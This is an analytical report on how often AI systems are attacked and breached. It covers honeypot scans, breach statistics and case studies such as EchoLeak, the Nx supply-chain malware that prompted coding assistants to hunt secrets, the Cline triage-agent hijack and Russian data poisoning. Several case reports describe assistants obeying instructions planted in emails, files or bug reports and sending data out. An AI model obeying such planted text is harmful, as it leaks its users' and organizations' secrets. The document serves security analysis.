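GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. Cohen and Fogel's decoy recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, or about 875 a day. These figures can't be added up or read as a trend, because a session may contain many requests and each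 firm decides what to count as an attack. The firms also sell protection against the attacks they count, which is a reason to be careful with words like "attack", though not to doubt the logs.

Requests to a decoy are not breaches, because a decoy has nothing to breach. Many of the requests would do little even on a real server. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, repeatedly found the title question in his decoy's logs, always in the same words. He explains that the senders are looking for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit. The number of requests also doesn't show how many attackers there are, since one program can send thousands of requests from changing addresses. Decoys are also deliberately left unlocked, and a server that required a password would keep most of these senders out.

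The decoys show that people are actively looking for open servers, and Symantec advises organizations to assume that strangers will find theirs soon after it goes online. Sysdig cites a count by independent researchers of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, in more than 130 countries. Some of those may be decoys too, and others may run models too weak to be worth using. But anyone can use an open server, so an attacker who finds one has usually succeeded already, whereas an attacker using prompt injection still has to get an agent to read the malicious text and follow it. Theft of access may therefore be one of the more common AI security breaches, even though the usual loss is a bill for computing.

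### From attempts to harm

The web figures allow a rough estimate of how many attempts would succeed. If ten million assistants each read a hundred random Common Crawl pages a day, they would come across about 8,000 injections a day. If they obeyed 1.6% of them, as the models did in Khodayari and colleagues' test, about 125 would succeed. Most of those would produce random numbers or a strange summary. About 125 of the 8,000 injections would contain a command or a request for secrets, and the assistants would obey about two of these a day.

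Every step of this estimate is uncertain. Assistants don't read pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites, which would reduce the total. The phrase search missed an unknown number of injections, which would raise it. The 1.6% comes mainly from harmless requests to models writing summaries, and a model might be less likely to obey a command to delete files. An attacker targeting a particular person would also choose a page that person's assistant is likely to read, so his chances depend little on the average page.

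The number of attempts is a poor guide to the possible damage, because whether the two successes a day did any harm would depend on the assistants' permissions. The hidden comment in the Gemini CLI bug report was one of 142.7 million items, but agents like the one it targeted often hold tokens that can change a project's code, which other people then install. Most of the 127,000 requests to Symantec's decoy would have failed against a server with a password.

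## Breach statistics: AI breaches compared with conventional cyber incidents

Breach statistics, unlike scans and decoys, count attacks that succeeded. Verizon builds its yearly report from the case records of almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, study several hundred breached organizations and estimate what the breaches cost them. The two studies give very different impressions of how common attacks on AI systems are, mainly because only IBM counts them separately.

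### How attackers get in, according to Verizon

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were confirmed breaches, meaning that data reached someone unauthorized. In breaches not caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of access, attackers most often got in through a software vulnerability (31%, up from 20% a year earlier). Phishing accounted for 16%, stolen or guessed passwords for 13%, and pretexting for 6%. In pretexting, the attacker keeps up a false identity in a live exchange, for example by phoning the help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a password.

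The share of breaches that began with passwords fell from 22% the previous year to 13%, partly because Verizon had just begun to list pretexting separately. Without that change, the share would have been 16%. These shares count only the first step of each attack, but passwords played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, appeared in 48%.

Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30%, though this group overlaps with the previous one. Verizon uses the term broadly, to cover suppliers that hold the victim's data, suppliers with a connection to the victim's network, and flaws in suppliers' software running on the victim's own machines. One of its examples is the 2025 theft of access tokens from Salesloft Drift. The thieves used the tokens to take customer data that companies such as Google and Cisco kept with Salesforce, a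 provider of sales software. Drift is a chatbot for sales websites, so this was arguably also an AI security breach, although the thieves did not have to trick the chatbot.

Verizon's report has no main category for attacks on AI systems. Verizon sorts targets into servers, people, users' devices, network equipment and storage media. If a prompt injection made an assistant email a customer list to a stranger, an analyst would probably record the hacking of a server. Stolen model weights might be recorded as "internal data" or "secrets", alongside office emails and business plans. The month-by-month review at the back of the report mentions successful jailbreaks of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025, but gives no count. So the absence of AI breaches from Verizon's totals doesn't show that there weren't any.

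Many of Verizon's figures about AI are easy to mistake for figures about attacks. Its section on "shadow AI" covers leaks, rather than attacks, by employees who use AI tools without their employer's approval. About 67% of people who used AI on work devices did so through personal accounts. Users most often uploaded source code, and 3.2% of the violations that monitoring software caught involved research or technical documents.

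Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) said that use of unapproved AI had tripled to 45% of employees, but in the full report 45% is the share who regularly use any AI on a work device, approved or not. The press release also described the 31% of breaches that began with a software vulnerability as occurring "in an AI world". Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) wrongly presented these software exploits as AI breaches in its headline, a misreading similar to Hackread's.

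### IBM's one in five

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarizes a study of 602 organizations that had suffered a breach. The average breach cost a record $4.99 million, 12% more than the year before. About one in five organizations reported an attack on their AI models or applications. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm summary, puts the figure at 21%, up from 13% in 2025.

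IBM (2026) reported that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", at an average cost of $6 million. These were mostly deepfake impersonations and AI-generated malware, so only the earlier one-in-five figure measures attacks on AI.

The 21% figure is a share of organizations that had already had a breach, not of all organizations. If, to use an invented rate, 500 of 10,000 companies suffer a breach in a given year and 21% of those report an attack on their AI, that is 105 companies, or about 1% of the total. In this example, treating 21% as a company's yearly risk would overestimate it twentyfold.

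Baker Donelson also describes the 21% as a share of all breaches, but it is a share of companies. A company that had three conventional breaches and one attack on its AI counts toward the 21%, though only a quarter of its breaches involved AI. If many companies had several breaches, attacks on AI could make up much less than a fifth of all breaches.

The rise from 13% to 21%, or from about 78 of 600 companies to 126 of 602, is probably too large to be due to chance if the two samples are comparable. But companies also had more AI to attack. In Verizon's figures, the share of employees who regularly use AI on work devices tripled from 15% to 45% over a similar period. If attacks on AI increased by a factor of 1.6 while its use tripled, the risk per user would have fallen by almost half. This is an illustration rather than a finding, because the two studies cover different companies. A proper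 rate would require the number of AI systems in use, which neither study includes.

### Do AI breaches cost more?

IBM reports that breaches involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, about 18% above the overall average, and those involving model inversion cost $6.07 million, about 22% above it. In model inversion, the attacker questions a model and works out from its answers some of the private data it was trained on. Someone might put thousands of varied questions to a hospital's diagnostic model and infer, without opening the hospital's database, that a particular patient's records were in the training data and what illness he had.

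The difficulty of repair may explain the higher cost. OODA Loop's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* quotes IBM's researchers, who say such attacks undermine how a model reasons, so repair goes beyond technical recovery into "trust and governance". A company can change a stolen password, but after a model inversion it may have to retrain the model without the sensitive records, and it can't take back what the attacker has learned.

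Still, people can find an explanation for almost any number, and the difference may not be real. The 126 or so companies with an attack on AI are divided among several kinds of attack. If there were six kinds of equal size, each would have 21 companies. Breach costs vary a lot, and if their standard deviation were $4 million (another invented figure), the average of 21 companies would typically be off by about $0.9 million through chance alone, which is as large as the whole premium for prompt injection. IBM also singled out the most expensive kinds of attack, and when groups are small, the most expensive are likely to include some that happened to contain a few companies with unusually expensive breaches.

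Other differences between companies affect the cost of a breach much more than whether the attacker targeted their AI. Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025), an account of IBM's previous study, gives an average of $10.2 million for the United States, against $4.4 million worldwide. A group with somewhat more American companies than the rest would look expensive for that reason alone. In the same study, breaches by malicious insiders cost $4.9 million, about 11% above that year's average. The worldwide average was $4.8 million in 2024, fell by $0.4 million in 2025, and rose by more than half a million the year after. Prompt injection looks like one of the costlier kinds of breach rather than a different order of harm.

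The causes IBM found were also mostly familiar. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes 27% of the attacks on AI to compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and another 27% to misconfigured cloud services. IBM concludes that many AI breaches resulted from weaknesses in companies' wider systems rather than flaws in a particular model. It found similar rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors.

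This supports the view that AI breaches are ordinary cyber incidents, but it also makes the one-in-five figure harder to interpret. If a company leaves a cloud storage folder of training data open to the internet, a respondent may well call it an AI breach, even though the same mistake with payroll records would have counted as a conventional one. Some of the rise since 2025 could therefore come from companies making the same mistakes as before, but with AI-related files.

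IBM's advice about access control has better support. Of the organizations with an attack on AI, 92% lacked proper access controls for it. That figure would mean little if nearly everyone lacked them, but 40% of the organizations in the study reported having such controls. The ones with attacks were therefore worse protected than the rest. (They may also have judged their controls more harshly after the attack, which would exaggerate the gap.)

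In the 2025 study, 31% of organizations with a security incident involving AI they had officially approved had their operations disrupted and sensitive data accessed without authorization, according to Security Management. Only 17% reported damage to their reputation. Companies may not want to admit such damage, or may not have seen it yet, but most of these incidents apparently drew little attention outside the organization.

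### Incident databases and vulnerability counts

The AI Incident Database collects reports from journalists, researchers and the public about harm involving AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) cites a count of 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports as of March 2026. These include some that involved no attacker, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. The database has fields for the attacker's intent and the technical cause, but contributors often leave them empty, so it is hard to count security breaches separately.

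*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) matched 320 incidents from the database to 47 AI companies. Most concerned content safety, meaning harmful or false material that a model produced, whereas companies' security policies and academic papers focus on technical vulnerabilities. An increase in AI incidents therefore isn't evidence of an increase in AI security breaches, because it could come entirely from content safety incidents such as chatbots giving bad advice.

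Counts based on press coverage are also skewed toward newsworthy incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents by searching news articles, so it misses any that the press didn't cover. A deepfake of a celebrity gets many articles, while a poisoned quality-control model at a small manufacturer would probably get none. The totals also rise when journalists become more interested in AI, even if the number of incidents stays the same. Counting reports instead of incidents would inflate the totals further, because the average incident in the AI Incident Database has about four reports.

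Collections devoted to security are more relevant but small. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the website of the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project. One of the ten reports describes a model that rated the emotion of a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on the country named in it, which is a bias rather than a breach. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from an American non-profit, describes the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It helps security teams plan their defences, but it isn't a complete count of attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one study that drew 89 real-world attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, and another that counted 500 attacks in a dataset based on ATLAS. The gap suggests that the totals depend heavily on what researchers accept as a case.

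Vulnerability counts are much larger. The CVE system gives a public number to each known security flaw in software or hardware. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues), a study by the security firm TrendAI, used keywords and a language model to pick out the flaws that affect AI. It found 2,130 published in 2025, or 4.42% of that year's total. The number of AI flaws rose 34.6% from 2024, while the number of all flaws rose 17.9%.

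A little over half of the 6,086 AI flaws published since 2018 affect graphics processors and related hardware or software. Many of the same drivers run on gaming computers, so counting all of these as AI flaws requires a broad definition. Agents are a small category, but flaws affecting them rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025. Among all flaws with a recorded type, the most common was cross-site scripting, a weakness of ordinary websites.

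A CVE number records that somebody found a flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The growth therefore does not by itself show that attackers are paying more attention to AI, which is how Girnus and colleagues interpret it. In 2021 the number of recorded AI flaws jumped from 194 to 539 because Google had thoroughly audited TensorFlow, its software for building AI models. The audit presumably made TensorFlow's users safer, even though it raised the count.

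Attackers may exploit only a small fraction of these AI flaws. The US government's list of vulnerabilities with known exploitation had 1,526 entries in February 2026, according to Verizon, equal to about 0.5% of the 330,239 flaws in TrendAI's database. If the AI flaws were typical, about 28 of the 6,086 would be on the list. This estimate is rough because the AI flaws may not be typical and the list omits undetected exploitation. CVE numbers are also better suited to bugs in a particular product than to prompt injection, which exploits a weakness common to all present language models.

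### The largest conventional incidents

These averages and counts are a poor guide to how bad a breach can get. The largest conventional incidents are the best comparison for that, and the costliest of them did about 2,000 times as much damage as IBM's average breach.

NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware, spread in 2017 from the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. Wired later reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident rather than an attack. The security firm sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including some at airlines and hospitals. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

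Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. A ransomware attack in February 2024 stopped much of that traffic. According to the US health department, the attackers may have obtained the data of about 193 million people, more than half the country's population.

In September 2025 ransomware halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. Verizon calls it the most economically damaging cyberattack in British history and reports that it affected about 5,000 organizations, many of them downstream of the company. The government provided loans, and the stoppage contributed to lower economic growth than forecasters expected. An attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer earlier that year disrupted online sales, stock tracking and refrigerator monitoring.

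| Incident or type of breach | Loss or people affected | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | more than $10 billion | White House, via Wired |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion (largest US companies only) | Parametrix |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | Verizon |
| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | £300 million | Verizon |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | about 193 million people | US health department |
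| Model inversion, average | $6.07 million | IBM |
| Prompt injection, average | $5.89 million | IBM |
| Breach of any kind, average | $4.99 million | IBM |

The AI entries are averages because there doesn't seem to be a well-documented loss estimate for a single AI security breach that would rank with the large incidents. The Jaguar Land Rover loss was about 400 times the average for model inversion, the most expensive category in IBM's summary. The Salesloft Drift thefts, if they count as an AI breach, are a better candidate for the largest AI loss. They reached many more companies than a typical breach, but their total cost is harder to establish than the number of companies affected.

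The record of AI breaches is too short to show whether they are as likely as conventional breaches to cause an extreme loss. Comparing the average AI breach with the worst conventional ones doesn't settle this, because the average conventional breach is also tiny beside Jaguar Land Rover's. Suppose that one breach in 20,000 causes a billion-dollar loss, which is about the rate implied by a single case like Jaguar Land Rover's among Verizon's 22,000 breaches. If AI breaches carried the same risk and there had been a thousand of them, there would still be a 95% chance that none had caused a billion-dollar loss.

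The lack of a catastrophic AI breach so far is only weak evidence that AI breaches are safer than conventional ones. It is no evidence that they are more dangerous, so people who call them a societal-scale risk have to argue from something other than past losses. Some conventional incidents have already met the definition of a societal-scale risk or come close to it. The attack on Change Healthcare, for example, disrupted an essential service and exposed data on a large part of the US population.

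The big incidents also did most of their economic damage by interrupting operations. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update reached many organizations through shared software, while Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover each had many other businesses depending on them. The theft of a customer list rarely causes that kind of disruption. An AI breach would be more likely to reach this scale if it disabled or hijacked a system that many organizations relied on for their daily work. The chance of that depends more on how companies use AI than on how often attackers steal data from chatbots.

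### Missing breaches and invented ones

Both kinds of breach are under-reported, though not necessarily to the same degree. Verizon says that many breaches go unreported and that victims haven't yet discovered many others. With ransomware, companies that pay quickly sometimes never appear on the criminals' public lists of victims. Since May 2025, Australia has tried to fill this gap by requiring companies with a turnover of at least A$3 million to report any ransom payment to the government within 72 hours.

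An AI breach may be harder to notice than a conventional one. A thief who copies a database may leave a record of an unfamiliar login or a large data transfer. If a planted sentence makes an assistant forward an invoice, the log shows the assistant using its normal account for a permitted action. Model inversion can look like a customer asking a lot of questions. Victims who notice something may describe it as an odd mistake by the AI and never look for an attacker.

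Outsiders who find a weakness may also have no way to report it. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Where policies addressed particular problems, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection and only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. Some companies treat a jailbreak as unwanted behaviour rather than a security flaw, so security statistics may omit it.

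Overcounting happens as well. Ransomware gangs publish the names of victims to advertise their success, and Verizon thinks some of those names are recycled from old breaches or made up. In cases where Verizon knows the outcome, 31% of victims paid. But when it compared the gangs' lists with payments into their known cryptocurrency accounts, the typical gang had been paid by the equivalent of only about 9% of its listed victims. Invented victims would help explain the gap, though part of it could also come from victims who paid quickly and were never listed.

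A loose definition can inflate the number of AI breaches even when everyone reports honestly. It is hard to say whether this outweighs the breaches that victims miss. The undetected cases are probably more numerous, since so few organizations are looking for them, but they are also likely to be milder. A breach that stopped a factory or emptied a bank's accounts would be hard to overlook, whatever the victim called it.

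Timing is another weakness of all these figures. Verizon's data end in October 2025, so they exclude the agent break-ins of 2026. Verizon acknowledges in its press release that the data also predate the latest frontier models. If attacks on AI systems became much more frequent or damaging during 2026, the next edition would be the first that could show the change, and only if Verizon put such attacks in a separate category.

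## Case reports: hijacked and poisoned AI systems

Case reports show how an attack on an AI system worked and why the damage stopped where it did, which statistics rarely do. Most reports come from someone with a stake in how the incident is described, usually the security firm that found the flaw or the company whose system had it. In the best-documented cases since 2025, the firm and the company mostly agree about the flaw but sometimes disagree about the damage.

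### Flaws with no known victims

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that they could extract a company's confidential data by emailing one of its employees. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches its user's emails and files to answer questions. More than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024. As *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains, the employee didn't have to click on anything. When he later asked Copilot a work question, it read the email, followed the instructions in it, and put confidential text into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer then contacted that address automatically, which sent the text to the attacker.

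Microsoft had protections at several points. One filter looked for suspicious instructions in incoming text, another removed outside links from answers, and the program could load images only from approved sites. The researchers got past all of them, using a Microsoft service on the approved list to get around the image restriction. They reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May. The public learned of it in June, and by then customers didn't need to do anything.

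Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while it scored 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from an AI product in commercial use. However, the only confirmed exploit was the researchers' own demonstration, and Microsoft reported no attacks on customers.

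A lack of known victims is less reassuring when victims would have had trouble noticing. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, sent the stolen data from the provider's servers instead of the user's computer, so a company's own monitoring could have missed it. The repair came in early August 2025, about two months after the report of the flaw. An assistant's own warnings may not help either. Salt Labs, a security research team, emailed disguised code to Manus, a popular AI agent connected to a Gmail account. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus did alert its user, but only after it had run the code. (The code was harmless, and a repair followed.)

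In February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, used an AI agent to find a way into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the weakness was SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Lilli had been running for over two years, and by CodeWall's account McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing.

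The consulting firm Milliman presents CodeWall's figures as fact, describing a theft of 46.5 million chat messages and the credentials of 57,000 users. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw and says the firm fixed it within hours. But it also says an investigation with outside experts found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. Both accounts could be partly right, because the flaw could have exposed 46.5 million messages without anyone copying them. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by someone not involved in the test, describes the flaw as credible but says the claimed scope is not fully proven.

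CodeWall also claimed that its agent could change the database. If Lilli's standing instructions were stored there, an intruder could have edited them to alter the advice that thousands of consultants received. That might have been worse than reading their old conversations.

### A sabotage attempt that failed

In July 2025 an attacker tampered with Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. Amazon Web Services' *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and Amazon's automated process then included it in a release for users.

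Nobody seems to have suffered any damage, because the malicious code contained a syntax error and didn't run. That may have been luck, or the attacker may never have intended harm. According to the security news site BeyondMachines, he contacted 404 Media to expose Amazon's "AI security theater", and the public learned of the attack from 404 Media's report. AWS published its own notice on 23 July. The attacker may have wanted to embarrass Amazon without destroying its customers' work, but a criminal with the same token could have tested the code before releasing it.

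### Attacks with victims

The following month, an attack on another programming tool, Nx, did much more damage. Programmers use Nx to assemble software, and it had 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). On 26 August an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions. These collected passwords and access tokens from programmers' computers and posted them on public pages under the programmers' own GitHub accounts. They also prompted any AI coding assistant they found to search for files worth stealing.

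*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a report by the cloud security firm Wiz, says that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. In a second phase, attackers used the leaked tokens to access at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them belonging to organizations, and made more than 6,700 private code repositories public. One organization had over 700 repositories exposed.

The AI assistants contributed little to this. Only about half of the victims had one installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restrictions blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Overall, the assistants helped extract data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files taken with the assistants' help, compared with more than 2,000 leaked in the whole attack. The case belongs with conventional supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker reaches many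 victims by corrupting something they all install.

The response was also slow. More than a day after GitHub had taken down the pages with the secrets, almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked. Wiz contacted over 50 major organizations, and the vast majority said they had not known they were affected.

Prompt injection apparently played a larger part in the attack on Cline, another coding assistant. Cline's developers used a Claude-based AI agent to sort bug reports from the public. According to *Clinejection*, by the researcher who found the flaw, anyone with a GitHub account could plant instructions in a report and use the agent to reach the passwords for publishing new versions of Cline. The flaw was open from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, and the researcher thought attackers could have used it to send malware to millions of developers.

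On 17 February someone published a tampered version. According to the company's account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), the intruder used a compromised publishing token and changed only one thing, adding a script that also installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that the attacker spotted the researcher's public test of the flaw before he announced it, and used the same flaw to steal the secrets. If that is right, the stolen token still worked eight days after the flaw was closed.

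The tampered version was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations. Probably fewer than 4,000 people were affected, because automated systems also download such packages. For most of those people, the known harm was the installation of a program they hadn't asked for. The attacker could presumably have added something like the Nx malware instead.

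There is also some evidence of attacks on individual users. The security firm Forever Security says it found a file on a customer's computer that was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions for an AI agent to install malware and send out login tokens. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The firm could only guess that the file had come from a compromised website.

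### Tay and the question of poisoned models

The best-known early case of users corrupting a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours, users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologized and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told Tay to say, which isn't poisoning, but Microsoft had also designed Tay to learn from its conversations.

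The results were public and very embarrassing for Microsoft, but nobody lost money or private data. The same method would not work on most current chatbots, because their weights don't change during a conversation. An attacker would have to get material into the training data and wait for the next model, or put it where the chatbot will find it when searching the web.

The pro-Russian Pravda network may be trying both. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a new language model, cites investigations that found more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 alone, apparently aimed more at AI training data than at human readers. The model's developers removed the network's sites from their training data and, as far as they knew, were the first to filter out state propaganda this way.

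### How often do chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims?

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from a Moscow-based "news" network. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots debunked the claims 48% of the time and gave no real answer 18% of the time.

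*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study from April 2025, found a much lower rate than NewsGuard did. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeated them in two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim, and 34 cited a site from the network, usually with a caution. The researchers criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all of its questions, for using obscure ones meant to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim even if they flagged it as disinformation.

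They attribute most of the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Nearly all came in answers to very specific questions that closely matched the network's own stories. They argue that if the network had succeeded in manipulating the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to many kinds of questions.

This argument isn't entirely convincing, because a propagandist has good reason to fill those gaps. They would find it very hard to outweigh the world's newspapers on the causes of the war in Ukraine, but could easily be the only source on an invented event in a small village. The study acknowledges that data voids can be artificial. Lawfare also distinguishes false stories that end up in a chatbot's sources unintentionally from deliberate attempts to plant them, but a reader who gets the false answer is misled either way.

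The study is also smaller than it looks, because all 416 answers came from the same 13 questions on a single day. The difference between 5% and 33% may therefore come largely from the choice of questions and the rules for counting.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation-tracking group GDI, shows how much the results depend on the questions asked. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70% of answers and Mistral in 71%, but many of those answers attributed or questioned the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all answers).

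In one example, Mistral said that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude gave the Russian defence ministry's version but added that it could find no independent confirmation. Russian state media had made the claim only weeks earlier, so both models had almost certainly found it by searching the web. The example shows a weakness in how chatbots choose their sources and isn't evidence that anyone had poisoned their training data.

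Blocking bad sites may not be a sufficient remedy. In GDI's test, blocking 191 sites removed nearly all of them from Claude's search results but made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the claims. The sample was only 34 pairs of answers, but a blocklist would still miss a story that other websites have copied.

Other tests found rates in between. The German broadcaster NDR found the network among the sources for 2 of 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a different, EU-sanctioned Russian outlet. In that test, 16.6% of answers used the outlet's material in a way that could spread propaganda, while 52% rejected or refuted the claims, according to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian summary of Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).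 OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT.

How often ordinary people get such answers depends on what they ask, so none of these rates measures it. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month, or at least one for every 900 or so of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. The estimate is very rough. It assumes that each person who gets news from chatbots makes one visit a month, which is probably too low, and it uses Google searches as a stand-in for what people ask chatbots. It also doesn't measure how many people came to believe something false.

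Souly and colleagues only trained models to produce gibberish, which is much easier than changing what they say about a war covered by thousands of other sources. Centrum.cz connects the network to this experiment and says that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. If 250 articles were enough to change what models say about the war, a network that publishes millions should have had far more success.

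Neither Tay nor the Pravda network is a confirmed case of an attacker poisoning the training of a deployed frontier model. Such an attack would be hard to confirm, because someone would have to find the planted documents among trillions of tokens and show that the model would have behaved differently without them. Outsiders usually can't see the training data.

### Was the model or the software at fault?

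Analysts can look for the decisive weakness in a hijacking case by asking whether the attack would have failed if the model had ignored the attacker, and whether an ordinary security measure would also have stopped it.

| Case | Would it have failed if the model had ignored the attacker? | Ordinary measure that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | No automatic contact with outside addresses |
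| Cline | Yes, if the outside investigation is right | No path from the bug-sorting agent to the publishing passwords |
| Amazon Q | No | An access token with narrower permissions |
| Nx | No, though slightly fewer secrets would have leaked | Better protection of the publishing token |
| Lilli | No | Separating database commands from user input |

Only two of the five cases depended on the model following instructions, and in both an ordinary security measure would have been enough. This supports the view that AI breaches are ordinary cyber incidents. It also fits the advice of David C at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to limit what a manipulated model can do.

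But permissions also make an assistant useful. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping emails from outsiders separate from a company's internal documents. They report that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, but note that Copilot may then ignore relevant information. A salesman checking whether a customer's latest offer fits the company's budget needs an assistant that reads both. Companies will be tempted to give it that access, so attacks that depend on the model following malicious instructions may become more common even though the remedy is well known.

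### What it would take for one hijack to become a public crisis

The tampered version of Cline was available for eight hours and had about 500 downloads an hour. At that rate, it would have had 360,000 in a month. A more popular program that updates itself automatically could reach that number much faster, because an attack's reach scales with the number of users multiplied by the time before detection.

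A shared supplier makes a large attack possible but can also end it quickly. EchoLeak affected a service that thousands of businesses used, and Microsoft could fix it for all of them at once. Amazon could withdraw the tampered version of its extension but had to ask users to remove the copies already installed. In the Nx attack, removing the malicious software would not have been enough, because the attacker already had the victims' passwords.

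Attackers can also use credentials stolen from one victim to attack others. Wiz found that almost 100 of the publishing tokens stolen in the first phase of the Nx attack still worked when it wrote its report. Each could let an attacker tamper with another package and steal more tokens from the people who installed it. The attack keeps growing until someone intervenes if each tampered package leads on average to more than one other, but dies out by itself if the average is below one.

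Copilot could leak documents, but the EchoLeak researchers did not use it to move money or operate machines. None of the other cases involved physical systems either. A Menlo survey quoted by TechRadar found that more consumers had given agents access to their email (36%) than to their financial accounts (20%). If an injection worked on a large share of agents with payment permissions, many people could lose money on the same day. Banks might be able to reverse some of those payments, unlike injuries caused by a hijacked machine.

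We know about several of these attacks partly because the attackers were conspicuous. The Amazon Q attacker contacted a journalist, the Nx malware posted what it stole on public pages, and the tampered version of Cline installed a program that people could notice. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would do none of this. If such an attacker had been the one to find EchoLeak in January 2025, he could have read companies' documents until someone else discovered the flaw. The researchers who did find it still waited about four months for the full repair.

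## Model theft: leaks, espionage and security assessments

A thief who copies a model has good reason to hide it, and the victim may not notice because its own copy still works. How much the public learns depends on what the thief took. Distillation leaves queries in the developer's logs, so developers can publish figures for it. The theft of know-how (code, designs and research results) becomes public mostly through court cases and former employees. Copying the weights would be the most direct way to get a finished model, but there is hardly any public record of it.

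### Leaked weights

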